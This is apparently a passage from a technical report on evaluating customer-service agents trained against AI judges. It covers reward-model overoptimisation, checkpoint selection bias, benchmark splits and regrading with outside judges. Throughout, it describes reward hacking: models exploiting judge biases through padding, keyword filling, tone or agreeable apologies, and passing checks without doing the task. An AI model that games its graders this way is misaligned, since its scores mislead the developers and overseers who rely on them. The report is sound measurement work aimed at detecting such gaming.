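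The correlation could well be high when one judge grades everything. In *When Judgment Becomes Noise*, Feuer, Tseng and colleagues (2025) had four judges compare chatbot answers on correctness, completeness, safety, conciseness and style in a single call. For most pairs of criteria, the rank correlation between the grades was above 0.93. Grading each criterion separately changed the scores considerably but not the ranking of the models.

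Those correlations are between grades, but the formula needs correlations between biases. Answers that are more correct may also be more complete, so grades can move together without any bias. *LLM Judges as Raters* tried to remove this effect by estimating each essay's quality and correlating what was left of the judge's grades after accounting for it. The average correlation fell to 0.26, ranging from 0.15 to 0.49 across judges. In a separate test on six cheaper judges, grading each dimension in a separate call lowered the median correlation from 0.31 to 0.16. With five dimensions, that would reduce the standard deviation of the average bias from 0.67σ to 0.57σ, a modest improvement for five times as many calls.

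The lower figures may be too low for this purpose. If all 12 judges share a preference, such as one for long essays, part of it would be counted as essay quality and so be missing from the remainder. Neither study trained a model against its judges, so neither measured how biases on different dimensions grow together during training. A value of 0.9 is a plausible bad case for a service agent, but it is not a measurement.

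The variance formula is also optimistic because it treats the bias gains as random, but training favours whatever raises the total. If a polite, confident tone raises the judge's grade by 0.1 on every dimension, the average rises by 0.1, however many dimensions there are.

Extra dimensions protect best when one of them penalises a habit that another rewards. Long explanations, for example, might raise the adaptability grade and lower the efficiency grade, making the correlation between the two negative. With five dimensions and a correlation of −0.25 between every pair, the variance of the average would be zero. A developer can add such dimensions for exploits they expect, such as padding, but is unlikely to have one for a habit they haven't noticed.

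### Choosing the best checkpoint

Developers usually save several copies of an agent, called checkpoints, during training and keep the one with the best score. If they also report that score as the result, it is too high on average, even when the judge has no bias, because luck is likely to have raised the best score.

Suppose N checkpoints are equally good and each score has independent, normally distributed noise with standard deviation s. On average, the winning score exceeds the true quality by s × m_N, where m_N is the expected maximum of N draws from a standard normal distribution. For ten checkpoints, m_N is about 1.54. With s = 0.02, as in the earlier example of 100 conversations, the winner looks about 0.03 better than it is. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (Hu and Tang, 2026) gives m_N as 1.03 for four candidates and 1.77 for 16, which would inflate the winning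 score here by about 0.02 and 0.035.

The inflation is smaller when the checkpoints truly differ, because part of the winner's lead is then real. If true quality also varies between checkpoints with a standard deviation of 0.02, the expected inflation for ten checkpoints falls to about 0.022. The inflation is also smaller when the checkpoints share some of their error. An unusually easy set of tasks, for example, raises every checkpoint's score and doesn't affect which one is chosen.

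Repeated selection on the same few tasks can inflate a score much more. Hu and Tang had Qwen models rewrite their own instructions for short classification and mathematics tasks. In each round the model wrote four new versions, and the program kept the best one if it beat the current version on a small set of test items, which stayed the same in every round. By the end, the score on a set of 16 items was 13 to 20 percentage points higher than accuracy on 600 held-out items. With 256 items, the difference was 1 to 5 points.

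The remedy is to choose the checkpoint on one set of tasks and report its score on another. When Hu and Tang compared the first and last instructions on 64 fresh items, they no longer overstated the gain on average, though a single estimate was still off by about 6 points. For a service agent, the fresh test should score both the untrained agent and the chosen checkpoint, using enough conversations to detect a gain of the size the developer is looking for.

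Testing on new tasks doesn't correct the choice of checkpoint if the judge's bias influenced it. If the ten checkpoints differ mainly in how often they apologise, a judge biased towards apologies will give the most apologetic one the highest score on both the original tasks and new ones. More judges help only if their biases differ. Arbuzov calculates how far the winner among 20 equally good models is overstated when judges are biased towards particular models. With the chosen settings, one judge overstates the winner by 2.09 on a log-odds scale. Ten judges with unrelated biases reduce this to 0.66, but ten judges whose biases correlate at 0.9 reduce it only to 1.07.

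### The 2022 experiment on overoptimisation

Researchers had often observed overoptimisation before 2022, but they had rarely measured it carefully because human preference labels were expensive. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) avoided this cost by replacing the human labellers with a reward model of 6 billion parameters. They treated its score as the true reward and called it the "gold" reward. The model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, always marking the one with the higher gold score as better. Gao and colleagues then used these labels to train smaller "proxy" reward models, which had between 3 million and 3 billion parameters.

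They optimised a language model against each proxy in two ways. In best-of-n sampling, the language model writes n answers and the proxy picks the one it scores highest. In reinforcement learning, the proxy's score is the training reward. Because the gold model could easily grade any answer, they could track both the proxy's score and the quality it was supposed to represent.

They plotted the gold score against d, the square root of the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the optimised model and the original. KL divergence measures how far the model's distribution of answers has moved, and is zero at the start. For best-of-n it equals log n − (n − 1)/n, so choosing the best of 1,000 answers gives a divergence of about 5.9 and a d of about 2.4. With the original model's average score set to zero, two curves fitted the results well:

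best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

The constants α and β depend on the proxy and differ between the two methods. Each curve peaks where its derivative is zero. The derivative is α − 2βd for best-of-n and α − β log d − β for reinforcement learning.

| Method | Gold score peaks at d = | Peak score | Whole gain lost at d = |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-n | α/(2β) | α²/(4β) | α/β |
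| Reinforcement learning | e^(α/β − 1) | β·e^(α/β − 1) | e^(α/β) |

(The distance at which the maximum score occurs is α/(2β), though one caption in the paper labels this as the maximum score itself.) Suppose, for illustration, that α is 1 and β is 0.5 under reinforcement learning. The gold score peaks at about 1.36 when d is 2.7 and falls back to its starting value by d = 7.4. The proxy's score keeps rising, roughly in proportion to d.

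The proxy and gold scores diverge on one question from the experiment, "What is full of holes but still holds water?" Of ten answers, the one a 12-million-parameter proxy scored highest was "A sponge", with a proxy score of 0.23 and a gold score of 0.48. Of 100 answers, the one it scored highest was a description of a tornado, with a proxy score of 0.90 and a gold score of −0.34. Results for single questions are erratic, and the gold score for this one recovered with many more answers to choose from. The curves are smooth only when Gao and colleagues average over many questions.

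They also worked out why noise alone can't produce the decline. Suppose the proxy equals the gold score plus independent noise, with both normally distributed. Then the expected gold gain among answers selected for a given proxy gain is

gold gain = proxy gain × Var(gold) / [Var(gold) + Var(noise)]

If the two variances are equal, half of the apparent gain is real. The real gain is smaller than the apparent one, but it still rises whenever the proxy rises. So if the gold score falls, something else must be the cause. Gao and colleagues mainly suspect that the model starts to write answers unlike those the proxy was trained on. For example, longer answers may have been better in the training data, but not at the lengths the optimised model reaches. In the terms used above, the bias grows as the agent changes.

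Penalising movement away from the original model had the same effect on the gold score as stopping early, so it did not raise the best gold score the model could reach. Larger proxies and more labels did help, but a developer still needs some equivalent of the gold score to fit α and β, or to see the peak and stop training there. With real customers, that means an independent measure of quality.

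Checking the judge before training is not enough on its own. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) found only a weak positive correlation between a reward model's accuracy and the performance of the model trained with it, and reward models of similar accuracy could lead to quite different results. A judge that agrees with experts on the untrained agent's conversations may agree with them less on the trained agent's conversations.

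Gao and colleagues tested models that wrote single answers to written instructions, without tools or customers. Their proxies were trained reward models rather than judges reading a rubric. Their gold standard was also a model, and they warn that errors shared by the reward models might keep the results from applying to real people. Later experiments with rubric judges have also found that scores and quality diverge, which makes the general pattern credible for service agents, but there's no good reason to expect the same formulas or peaks.

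### When reusing the reward is sound

The argument so far depends on a judge whose errors the agent can learn to exploit. Lambert, in the textbook chapter *Over Optimization*, calls overoptimisation unavoidable in training on human feedback because the reward is a learned model and therefore "soft". An end-state check is much less soft. If it measures what the developer cares about, the bias term is close to zero, and the measured gain on new tasks is a quality gain plus noise. Keeping the same check for testing is then an advantage, because a lower score on a different check could reflect either a failure to generalise or the change of test. This is ordinary generalisation testing, and the main danger is overfitting.

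The check doesn't have to be perfect. Let p be the share of conversations that the agent truly handles correctly, m the share of correct conversations that the check wrongly fails, and f the share of incorrect ones that it wrongly passes. Then

pass rate = p(1 − m) + (1 − p)f

If m and f stay the same during training, the gain in the pass rate is the true gain multiplied by (1 − m − f). With m = 0.02 and f = 0.10, a true gain of 10 percentage points appears as 8.8, so the check understates the improvement but shows the correct direction.

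If training raises f, the pass rate can rise even though the agent hasn't improved. Suppose the agent handles half of the conversations correctly both before and after training, but learns a kind of mistake that the check can't detect, so that f rises from 0.10 to 0.30. The pass rate then rises from 54% to 64%. Issuing a refund without the customer's confirmation is such a mistake if "correctly" includes following the shop's rules. The same check could still be perfectly accurate for the narrower claim that the agent leaves the right refund in the database.

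Several conditions must therefore hold before an end-state check can be reused as a test. The test tasks must be new in substance, not the Davis refund with another name and order number, and the developer must not have used them to choose a checkpoint. The agent must not be able to pass without doing the task, for example by reading the expected answer or exploiting a simulated user who reveals it. Any claim based on the score must be limited to what the check covers. Finally, a person or an outside judge must read a sample of passing conversations from before and after training to see whether wrong passes have become more common. This sample can be much smaller than a test they grade in full.

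A judge's score can also be useful on new tasks if the developer treats it as a minimum requirement. Training against a judge will rarely make the agent worse at appealing to that judge's biases, so the bias gain is probably zero or positive. If the score doesn't rise by more than the noise, the developer has little reason to think that quality rose. If it does, the improvement may be real. *When the LLM Judge Is Also a System Component* reports that using a judge to reorder search results also improved them according to human assessors, whose judgments were needed to establish the improvement.

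## Tests on new tasks and new business domains

Tasks are usually the easiest of the five parts of a test to hold out, because a developer only has to set some aside before training. How informative the result is depends on how much the test tasks differ from the training tasks and on whether the judge and the criteria also change.

### Degrees of separation

The table runs from the weakest separation to the strictest, for an agent that practised on the Davis refund.

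| What is new | Example of a test task | What the agent can reuse from training |
|---|---|---|
| Only the trajectory | Davis makes the same request in a fresh conversation | The correct outcome of this request |
| The task | Another customer returns a lamp paid for through PayPal | The shop's rules, tools and usual kinds of request |
| The business rules | The shop now allows a return and an exchange on one order | The tools and the kinds of request |
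| The domain | A traveller changes a flight | General habits, such as confirming before acting |
| The whole benchmark, including its scoring | Another organisation's shop, customers and checks | General habits, but not ones that only the training judge rewards |

Changing the rules tests whether the agent reads its instructions. An agent that had memorized "one request per order" would refuse Davis's exchange even after the shop had started to allow it. τ²-bench's task splits can't test for this because each domain comes with one set of rules, according to Sierra's repository. To run such a test, a developer would have to rewrite a rule and work out the correct end state again for every task it affects.

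### Recordings, tasks and variants

*DeltaTTG* tests a "progress meter", a model that reads an unfinished conversation and estimates how much the agent still has to write before it completes the task. *DeltaTTG* cuts each recording into many unfinished conversations, about 9,500 in all, and puts all those from one recording in either the training set or the test set. Otherwise the meter could train on the end of a conversation and then be tested on its beginning. Different recordings of the same task can still appear in both sets.

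This precaution doesn't separate tasks. Suppose each task has five recordings and a program randomly assigns each recording, with a 75% chance of it going to the training set. A test recording then has a 99.6% chance (1 − 0.25⁴) of sharing its task with at least one training recording. On the test set, the trained meter distinguished helpful steps from harmful ones 56.9% of the time, against 50.8% for direct prompting without this training. Some of that six-point advantage could come from recognising tasks.

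The remedy is to choose the unit before splitting the data, then keep everything that belongs to it on one side of the train-test split. *TabAgent* (2026), which trains small classifiers to pick tools, groups its τ²-bench recordings by task. *Rethinking the Role of Tool Graph Memory in Multi-Turn Tool Use* (2026) uses the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL), a benchmark of tool calls whose 800 multi-turn tasks include four variants of each underlying task. It holds out all four variants of 40 tasks, so the agent can't practise on a task and then be tested on the same task with one tool missing. *SENTINEL* (2026) groups 97 banking tasks by the company documents an agent needs to solve them, and keeps tasks that need the same documents on the same side.

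Testing an agent in new conversations about its training tasks doesn't show how it handles new tasks. *Trajectory2Gym* (2026) builds training conversations from the 50 airline tasks of τ-bench and tests on new conversations about the same 50 tasks, which it calls a seen-task setting. But its τ-bench average gives equal weight to this result and one on separate retail tasks, so the average doesn't show how well the agent performs in either setting.

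Test tasks can also reach an agent through its instructions, without any training. A Princeton leaderboard page, *TAU-bench Airline*, records that its maintainers removed one agent's results in December 2025 because the worked examples in the agent's instructions included test tasks.

### The official splits of τ²-bench

τ²-bench has an official division of its tasks into training and test sets, which *MemComposer* (2026) lists:

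| Domain | Training tasks | Test tasks | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retail | 74 | 40 | 114 |
| Airline | 30 | 20 | 50 |
| Telecom | 74 | 40 | 114 |

Sierra added the splits when it released an interface for reinforcement learning. At the time, it told users that they must use a third split, "base", if they were only evaluating an agent and not training it. The "base" split contains the complete task set, which keeps new scores comparable with older ones. The current instructions repeat the advice and make "base" the default.

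The default base split is wrong for an agent trained on the official training tasks, because it includes those tasks. Suppose the agent passes 85% of the 74 retail training tasks and 60% of the 40 test tasks. Its score on the base split would be (74 × 0.85 + 40 × 0.60) / 114, or 76%, which overstates its performance on new tasks by 16 points. A published score for an untrained model on all 114 tasks is a poor baseline, because the 40 test tasks may be easier or harder than the rest. The developer has to run the agent on those 40 tasks both with and without the training.

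The current version of the benchmark, τ³-bench, adds banking and voice tests. Barres, an author of τ²-bench, dates it to 18 March 2026. Sierra lists more than 75 corrections to individual tasks, which remove wrong expected actions, clarify ambiguous instructions and fix impossible constraints. Many of these corrections follow the audit in *SABER* (2025), which found contradictory booking rules in airline tasks, and retail customers who ask to pay "with the credit card" when several cards are on file. Another Princeton page, *τ-bench (airline, original)*, lists known problems in 24 of the 50 original airline tasks.

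An impossible task lowers scores both before and after training, so it mostly shrinks the measured gain. A consistent mistake in the answer key could do more damage. If the key always lists charging the first card on file as correct, an agent can learn to do that from the training tasks, and its test score will rise without any improvement in service. *SENTINEL* compared 2,572 failed banking conversations with the answer key, corrected the faulty tasks and tools it found, and graded every agent, including the baselines, with the corrected versions.

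Even correct test tasks may closely resemble the training tasks. Keren, Calderon and colleagues (2026) argue that task writers usually start from a story and derive the tool calls from it, and that the resulting tasks cover only a narrow part of what agents do with tools. Splitting such tasks at random leaves the same kinds of tool use missing from both the training set and the test set.

### CoreCraft and outside benchmarks

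An external benchmark removes most of these shared features at once. Mehta, Ritchie and colleagues (2026) report both kinds of test for one agent in *EnterpriseBench CORECRAFT*. They work at Surge AI, which built the training environment, so they have a commercial interest in showing that its benefits carry over.

CoreCraft simulates customer support at a fictional online seller of computer parts. It contains more than 2,500 records, such as orders, products and warranty terms, and gives the agent 23 tools. One task asks the agent to check whether the parts of a planned computer fit together, recommend replacements and work out the new total. Experts wrote a rubric for each task. Mehta and colleagues randomly chose 1,000 tasks for training and 150 for testing, and trained GLM 4.6, an open-weight model, with GRPO. In each round the agent made 16 attempts at a task. A judge graded the final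 response of each attempt, and the reward was the share of the rubric's criteria that the response met.

An attempt at one of the 150 held-out tasks passes only if it meets every criterion. The pass rate on these tasks rose from 25.37% to 36.76%. They involved the same company, tools and approach to writing rubrics as the training tasks. Mehta and colleagues also ran the agent on outside benchmarks. According to a later Surge AI paper, *ComplexConstraints and Beyond* (Mehta, Panavas and colleagues, 2026), GPT-5-mini was CoreCraft's training judge, while BFCL, τ²-bench and Toolathlon used their own official grading.

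| Test | Before | After | Gain in points | Share of failures removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoreCraft, held-out tasks | 25.4% | 36.8% | 11.4 | 15% |
| τ²-bench retail | 68.7% | 76.1% | 7.4 | 24% |
| Toolathlon, long tasks in many applications | 18.8% | 25.6% | 6.8 | 8% |
| BFCL, several tool calls at once | 91.0% | 95.5% | 4.5 | 50% |
| BFCL, single tool calls | 91.5% | 93.5% | 2.0 | 24% |

The agent gained 11.4 points on CoreCraft and 7.4 on τ²-bench retail, but it started with far fewer failures on τ²-bench retail, and the last column shows that training removed a larger share of them. On BFCL's parallel calls, the agent could have gained at most nine points. The two customer-service tests also differ in their products, rules, tools and difficulty, and any of these could account for four points in either direction. The difference between 11.4 and 7.4 therefore doesn't measure how much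 of the gain exists only under CoreCraft's own rubrics.

The fact that scores rose on outside benchmarks is more informative than how much they rose. CoreCraft's judge grades only the final response, whereas τ²-bench's retail score depends mainly on whether the database ends up correct. An agent that had only learned to write responses the judge scores highly would have been unlikely to improve on the retail tasks. The results suggest that some of the improvement on CoreCraft is real, but they don't show how much of the 11.39-point gain is. To find out, a developer would have to keep the CoreCraft tasks and change the grader.

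Mehta and colleagues also don't show that CoreCraft's realism caused the improvement. They trained only one base model and leave a comparison with simpler environments to future work.

Gains on one outside benchmark don't guarantee gains on another. *DeltaTTG* trained several versions of the small model Qwen3-4B in 985 synthetic tool-use environments. DAPO, a variant of GRPO, raised the model's score in three of BFCL's four categories, including multi-turn tool use, where it rose from 28.0% to 31.8%. But DAPO lowered the model's pass rate on the 278 customer-service tasks of τ²-bench from 27.3% to 19.8%. Ordinary GRPO left that rate almost unchanged at 26.3%, while *DeltaTTG*'s own method raised it to 33.1%. A developer who tested only tool calling would have missed the DAPO version's decline in customer service.

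### New questions with the training judge

Changing the tasks while keeping the judge gives a much weaker test. *Rubric-Grounded Reinforcement Learning* (Bhattarai, Boureima and colleagues, 2026), from Los Alamos National Laboratory, gives a clear example. It covers single answers to scientific questions, with no customers or tools, but its design is the one at issue for service agents.

The dataset contained about 100,000 questions generated from scientific and technical documents, each with a passage and a rubric of five to ten weighted criteria. Training used 70% of the questions, validation 15% and the final test 15%. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct was given only the question, and GPT-OSS-20B graded its answer using the passage and rubric. GPT-OSS-20B also graded all three versions of the model on the test questions. The untrained model earned 26.1% of the available reward, a version trained on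 written answers earned 41.8%, and the version trained with GRPO earned 71.7%.

Bhattarai and colleagues ask whether the model learned to answer well or to exploit the judge, and they describe four safeguards. The judge runs with little randomness. It must return its grades in a fixed format, and an invalid reply earns the model zero. It checks each answer against the source passage. Finally, the reward on validation questions rose along with the reward on training questions.

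Low randomness in the judge's grading reduces noise but leaves any consistent bias in place. The fixed format prevents errors in reading the grades. The passage should help the judge detect invented facts, so it is the most relevant protection against bias. The validation curve is good evidence against overfitting but not against overoptimisation, because GPT-OSS-20B graded the validation answers too. The rubrics also list expected keywords, so the model could have learned to fill its answers with plausible technical terms.

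Bhattarai and colleagues acknowledge this limit. They did not measure how well the judge agrees with people or other judges, and they write that the held-out reward alone does not rule out reward hacking specific to the judge. They also report no confidence intervals or repeated training runs.

The strongest evidence comes from four outside tests with fixed correct answers, where training raised accuracy by an average of 5.1 points. The gains were 0.9 and 2.8 points on two sets of mathematics problems, and 8.7 and 8.1 points on GPQA Main and GPQA Diamond, two overlapping sets of difficult science questions. GPQA questions have four choices, so the untrained model's scores of 25.2% on Main and 24.2% on Diamond were about what guessing would give. Training may have taught the model more science, better reasoning, or just how to arrive at a usable choice. An average gain of about five points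 on these tests can't validate a rise of 46 points on a different scale.

### Good next turns and failed conversations

Some tests use new tasks but never have the agent hold a whole conversation. *When Better Turns Do Not Make Better Agents* (Laskar, Fu and colleagues, 2026) compared this kind of test with whole-conversation tests on customer-support workflows at Dialpad, a business communications company. The study used supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to reproduce example replies, instead of reinforcement learning. The problem is still closely related, because the usual test measures the same task the model was trained on, which is producing the next turn after a correct history.

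Two copies of GPT-5 played customer and agent in 1,800 conversations about 130 workflows. Laskar and colleagues kept the 1,027 conversations that two other models both approved, and held out 84 of them for testing. These 84 contain 376 written replies and 166 tool calls by the agent. They split the data by conversation, so workflows from training can appear again in the test.

They tested four models, with 4 to 14 billion parameters, before and after fine-tuning. In the next-turn test, the model received the correct history and wrote one reply or tool call. In the whole-conversation test, it continued from its own earlier turns while a program supplied the customer's recorded lines. The program returned a result only if a tool call matched the recorded one exactly. Otherwise, the model could retry up to twice. The table gives averages or totals for the four models. The workflow counts cover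 the 77 conversations per model that required tools.

| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Next written reply acceptable | 33.2% | 58.4% |
| Next tool call acceptable | 17.8% | 23.7% |
| Next turn acceptable, both kinds | 28.5% | 47.7% |
| Next tool call identical to the recorded one | 3.5% | 8.5% |
| Workflow finished without an unresolved tool error | 0 of 308 | 11 of 308 |
| Whole workflow successful, according to a judge | 0 of 308 | 0 of 308 |

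When a test supplies a recorded history, each turn starts from the correct earlier steps even if the agent got them wrong, so an agent that fails to look up Davis's order can still earn credit for quoting the right refund. Written replies also make up 69% of the turns, so they largely determine the overall average, even though a workflow depends on its tool calls.

Multiplying success rates across turns also accounts for much of the gap. The best fine-tuned model, Qwen3-14B, produced an acceptable next turn 54.6% of the time, and the median conversation has six agent turns. If success on each turn were independent, so that errors didn't make later turns harder, all six turns would be acceptable in 0.546⁶, or 2.7%, of conversations. To get 60% of such conversations entirely right, an agent would need to succeed on about 92% of its turns.

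The whole-conversation test is probably too strict, because it rejects valid tool calls that differ from the recording and the recorded customer can't respond to what the agent says. When an agent has zero successes both before and after fine-tuning, the test can't show whether fine-tuning helped or harmed it. The next-turn score did rank the fine-tuned models in a sensible order. Qwen3-14B scored highest and finished eight workflows, Qwen3-4B came second and finished three, and the two Gemma models finished none. However, four models are too few to establish a pattern. The next-turn test may still be useful for choosing between agents, but its scores are a poor guide to how many customers an agent would serve successfully.

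### How many tasks are enough

Even a strict split leaves the uncertainty that comes from testing on a limited number of tasks. Suppose an agent passes 60% of 34 new tasks, with one conversation for each. If the tasks are a random sample of the requests that matter, the standard error is

√(0.6 × 0.4 / 34) = 0.084

The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors, or about 16 points, either way, so the agent's true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 44% to 76%. The official τ²-bench test sets are of similar size.

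| Tasks | 95% interval at 60% success |
|---|---|
| 20 (airline test set) | ±21 points |
| 40 (retail or telecom test set) | ±15 points |
| 100 (all three test sets) | ±10 points |
| 278 (all tasks in the three domains) | ±6 points |

Developers often run each task several times, as *MemComposer* does with four runs. Repetition shows how reliably the agent handles those tasks, but it can't show how the agent would handle others. Let V be the variance of the true success rate between tasks and W the average variance between runs of one task. With n tasks and k runs of each, the variance of the average score is

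(V + W/k) / n

Running each task more times reduces only the error from W, the variance between runs of the same task. Adding tasks also reduces the error from V, the variance in success rates between tasks. At 60% success, V and W add up to 0.24. If each is 0.12, the 95% confidence interval for 34 tasks narrows from ±16 points with one run per task to ±13 with four, and more runs can't bring it below about ±12.

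In the CoreCraft paper, Mehta and colleagues ran the trained agent three times on the same 108 Toolathlon tasks and reported a pass rate of 25.6% ± 0.6%. The agent passed 25.0%, 26.9% and 25.0% of the tasks in the three runs. The 0.6 matches the standard error of those three rates, so it measures only how much the average would vary if they repeated the same tasks.

The published totals also allow an estimate of the standard error for new tasks. The agent passed 19 tasks in all three runs and 70 in none. The remaining 19 tasks account for 26 passes, so it passed 12 of them once and 7 twice. This gives a standard error across tasks of 3.8 points, six times the reported figure. It would have been about 4.2 points with a single run and about 3.5 with unlimited runs. Most of the uncertainty comes from the choice of tasks, since the agent either always passed or always failed 89 of the 108.

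When a developer compares two versions of an agent, running both on the same tasks makes the comparison more precise, because an unusually hard task affects both. Suppose training raises the score on 40 retail tasks from 24 passes to 28, with six tasks newly passed and two newly failed. Treating the two scores as independent gives a gain of 10 points ± 21. Using the eight tasks whose results changed narrows the margin to ± 14, but the interval still includes zero. If results changed in the same proportions, the developer would need more than 70 tasks to exclude zero.

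These calculations assume that the tasks are independent. The 160 test tasks in the BFCL split consist of 40 tasks in four variants each. If an agent tends to pass or fail all four variants together, the 160 tasks provide little more information than 40 would.

For a claim about new business domains, the sample size is the number of domains tested. *DeltaTTG*'s method raised the success rate by 14 points in airline tasks and 8 in retail, and left it unchanged in telecom. The average gain is about 7 points, with a 95% interval of about ±17 points if the three domains are treated as a random sample of all service domains. Adding more airline or retail tasks would barely narrow that interval.

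## Experiments that regrade the same answers with another judge

Testing on new tasks doesn't correct the judge's errors. To look for those errors, a developer can save the agent's answers from before and after training and grade them again with a judge that wasn't used in training. The questions, answers and rubric stay the same, so any difference between the gains the two judges measure must come from the judges. For service agents, regrading also avoids the random variation that new conversations would introduce.

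Researchers have done most of this work on single answers to medical, scientific and instruction-following questions, where no customer replies and no database changes.

### A weak and a strong training judge

In May 2026, Mahmoud and colleagues published the most detailed experiment of this kind. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open-weight model, on medical questions and separately on science questions. For each subject, they trained it once with a weak judge (GPT-4o-mini) and once with a strong one (GPT-OSS-120B), keeping everything else the same. A panel of three outside judges (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) then regraded the answers using the same rubrics and grading instructions.

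Every 25 training steps, the model answered 300 test questions. For each criterion, Mahmoud and colleagues recorded whether the training judge credited it now but had not done so 25 steps earlier (N = 1), and whether all three outside judges rejected it (U = 1). With w as the criterion's weight, they define

exploitation rate = Σ w·N·U / Σ w·N

Suppose a refund agent newly earns credit for "returned the right item to the right card" (weight 5) and "gave both amounts before Davis chose" (weight 3). If the panel unanimously rejects only the credit for the amounts, the exploitation rate is 3 / 8, or 37.5%.

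The table compares this rate with each training judge's performance on the untrained model's answers to 1,000 questions per subject. "Wrongly credited" is the share of all criteria that the judge accepted but a majority of the panel rejected.

| Training judge and subject | Agreement with panel before training | Wrongly credited before training | Exploitation rate during training |
|---|---|---|---|
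| GPT-4o-mini, medicine | 82.9% | 10.3% | rose from 39% to 65% |
| GPT-4o-mini, science | 75.8% | 19.8% | rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, medicine | 92.1% | 4.8% | 15–21%, no upward trend |
| GPT-OSS-120B, science | 92.1% | 5.5% | 19–28%, no upward trend |

By the end of the medical run with the weak judge, about two thirds of the newly credited weight went to criteria that all three outside judges rejected. With larger models of 14 and 32 billion parameters, this share again started near 39% and rose by about 25 points.

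The exploitation rate is much higher than the judge's overall error rate because it covers only new credits. A judge is more likely to be wrong about a criterion it has just started to accept than about one it has accepted all along. The rate can also rise because real improvement slows. If a model gains 60 correct credits and 40 false ones in one period, the rate is 40%. If it later gains 20 correct credits and the same 40 false ones, the rate is 67%. The panel's score helps to interpret the change. In a separate series of checks on the medical run with the weak judge, the panel's score rose from 0.25 to 0.38 by step 250, then slipped to 0.36 by step 450. The training judge's score kept rising until the end or nearly the end of every run.

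The model trained with the weak judge therefore still finished better than it started, at least according to the panel's rubric grades. The training judge's scores overstated the improvement and did not show that the improvement had stopped.

Mahmoud and colleagues checked this result on HealthBench, a benchmark of medical conversations with rubrics written by physicians, using GPT-4.1 as the grader. The untrained model scored 0.214. The model trained with the weak judge peaked at 0.293 at step 200 and fell to 0.277 by step 450. The paper reports the loss as 25% of the earlier gain, but the listed scores give 19%. The model trained with the strong judge reached 0.319 at step 350 and stayed near that level. HealthBench changes the questions and criteria as well as the judge, so this check can't isolate the judge's contribution. It is still useful because the weak-judge model's score began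 to fall at about the same point as it did with the panel.

The paper also gives a way to detect the turning point without an outside judge. The researchers put the rubric into the trained model's instructions, had it write ten answers per question, and measured how probable the same model found those answers without the rubric. The difference between the probabilities with and without the rubric shrinks as the model learns to write as though it had been given the rubric. In all four runs, this measure peaked within 100 steps of the peak in the panel's score. It could help determine when to stop training and takes little computation, but it can't show whether the rubric's criteria are the right ones.

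### What the training judges wrongly credited

Mahmoud and colleagues collected 53,447 cases in which the training judge gave credit and the whole panel refused it. They had GPT-5.4 describe the fault in each case and a smaller model sort the descriptions into types. The refund examples here are illustrations.

| Type of error | Share | What it would look like in a refund |
|---|---|---|
| The judge accepts part of a requirement | 36.0% | The rubric requires both amounts, and the agent gives one |
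| The judge treats something implied as stated | 34.6% | The rubric requires an explicit yes, and the customer only sounds willing |
| The judge accepts something related but less precise | 29.4% | The rubric requires the agent to name the card, and the agent talks about refunds in general |

The weak judge gave about seven times as many of these false credits as the strong one, but the mix of types was almost the same for both and barely changed during training. A better judge therefore gives fewer false credits, but still gives some of every type. In the largest group, 32.9% of all cases, the criterion joined two requirements and the judge checked only one. Rubric writers should be able to reduce these errors by splitting such criteria in two.

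### The same judges with and without the rubric

An accurate judge can still reward the wrong thing if the rubric is incomplete. To test for this, Mahmoud and colleagues used 500 questions to compare the untrained model with the final medical model from the strong judge's training run. The three outside judges preferred the trained model on 85.8% of questions when they used the rubric, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4% when they graded without it.

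Without the rubric, the judges rated each answer from 1 to 7 on five qualities and overall.

| Quality | Original model | Trained model | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 | +1.07 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 | −0.85 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 | −2.91 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 | −1.10 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 | −0.15 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 | −1.02 |

The weighting of the rubrics probably explains this. About 90% of the weight goes to criteria that require something to be present, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a heading. Less than 9% goes to criteria for avoiding errors or unwanted content. During training, the share of inclusion criteria the model met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of avoidance criteria it met fell slightly, from 51.6% to 49.6%. Its answers became almost three times as long and contained more false claims. These are correlations,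 and establishing the cause would require training again with different weights.

The judges without the rubric still had instructions to rate a long list with several errors below a shorter, accurate answer, which works against the kind of answer the trained model had learned to write. No physicians compared the pairs, so it isn't certain that patients or doctors would share the judges' preference. The result was also much closer on HealthBench questions, where the trained model's answers grew by a factor of 1.7. On those questions, the judges without the rubric preferred the original in 57% of cases where both methods gave a clear winner.

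The experiment shows that the choice of criteria can reverse a verdict even when the judges stay the same. A developer who held out only the judge, and not the criteria, would have seen a clear improvement. Service agents face an equivalent risk when the rubric lists everything the agent should mention, because an agent could satisfy it by reciting every refund rule to a customer who only wants to return a bottle. Even a strong judge using the same rubric would probably still score that answer highly.

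### Two curves from the same answers

*Rubric Dropout*, from August 2026, regraded answers throughout training. GPT-4o-mini supplied the reward. Every 20 steps, GPT-4o-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.6 both graded the model's answers to test questions it had not trained on. Claude Sonnet 4.6 costs about 20 times as much per token as GPT-4o-mini. The medical test used 1,000 questions from the hard part of HealthBench, and the science test used 368 questions from ResearchQA.

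For an 8-billion-parameter model trained on medical questions, the scores from both judges rose at first. The outside judge's score peaked at 31.2% near step 240 and then declined, while the training judge's score climbed to 72%. The gap between them widened from 29 to 44 points. In science, the outside judge's score fell 21.5 points from its peak, to about 46% at step 600.

The size of the gap is hard to interpret by itself, because Claude Sonnet 4.6 may simply be stricter. Even a widening gap can be harmless. If the outside judge always gave half as many points as the training judge, then when the training judge's score rose from 40 to 70, the outside judge's score would rise from 20 to 35. The gap would grow from 20 to 35 points even though both scores improved.

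Scores that move in opposite directions are stronger evidence, because neither a constant bias nor a fixed difference in scale can make one judge's scores rise while the other's fall. They still don't show which judge is wrong, since the outside judge's bias may grow as the answers change.

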